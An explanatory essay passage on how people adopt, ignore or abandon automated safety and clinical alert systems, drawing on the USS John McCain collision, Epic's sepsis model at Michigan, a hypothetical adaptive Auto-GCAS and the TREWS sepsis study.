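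In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain, whose crew was unfamiliar with its automation, collided with an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. *Machine Failing* (2024) quotes the Navy's review, which criticised designers for adding automation without considering operators trained on older equipment. The ship's software did not learn, but an update to a system that does can similarly make users' knowledge out of date.

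An adaptive system might correct itself before people give up on it, but that would have been difficult at Michigan. If the hospital had needed 30 days to learn each patient's outcome, an alarm that retrained every night would have had no COVID-19 outcomes to learn from by the time nurses' complaints led to the pause. The software could have raised the alert threshold at once to keep the number of alerts steady, but it might then have missed patients who needed help.

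Learning from annoyed users could also make a system less safe. Suppose an adaptive version of Auto-GCAS starts with a margin of 1.5 seconds and waits 0.1 seconds longer each time a pilot overrides it. After 15 overrides, it would have no margin left. Pilots might like each version better than the last until a plane crashes. The real Auto-GCAS avoids this because its developers set the limit in flight tests, and pilots' later reactions do not change it.

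The cases also cannot show how often people abandon adaptive systems. They are well known because they went wrong or had unusually good results, and systems that people use without incident attract less attention. The 2026 review *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* says clinicians quickly start ignoring alerts that go off too often, but it bases this on the same Epic model, so it adds little independent evidence.

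### When refusal is right

Refusing to use a system is sensible when using it does more harm than good in the conditions at hand. Epic's sepsis alarm performed poorly even before the pandemic. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* describes a test on Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019. About 70 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model flagged about 180 stays, but only about 22 of these involved sepsis, so it missed roughly two-thirds of the cases. Staff had to check about eight patients for each real case, and Kamran and colleagues showed that many alerts came after doctors had already begun to act.

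Whether those checks are worthwhile also depends on how busy the staff are. If each check takes ten minutes, the 953 daily alerts across the 24 hospitals before the pandemic would have taken 159 staff hours a day, and the 1,504 daily alerts five weeks after the first case would have taken 251. A ward might reasonably stop using an alarm in April that it accepted in February, even if the alarm's accuracy hasn't changed.

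Ignoring a good alarm can also harm patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of another sepsis system, TREWS, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The study did not randomize which alerts clinicians acted on, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

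Organisations can also be too slow to stop using a system, as the long use of Epic's first version suggests. An individual nurse can ignore an alarm, but then nobody else learns why, and the alarm keeps interrupting colleagues. Michigan's nurses did something more useful by reporting the problem to people who could switch the alerts off. A hospital that switches alerts off can keep running the model in shadow mode and decide in advance what results would justify turning them back on.
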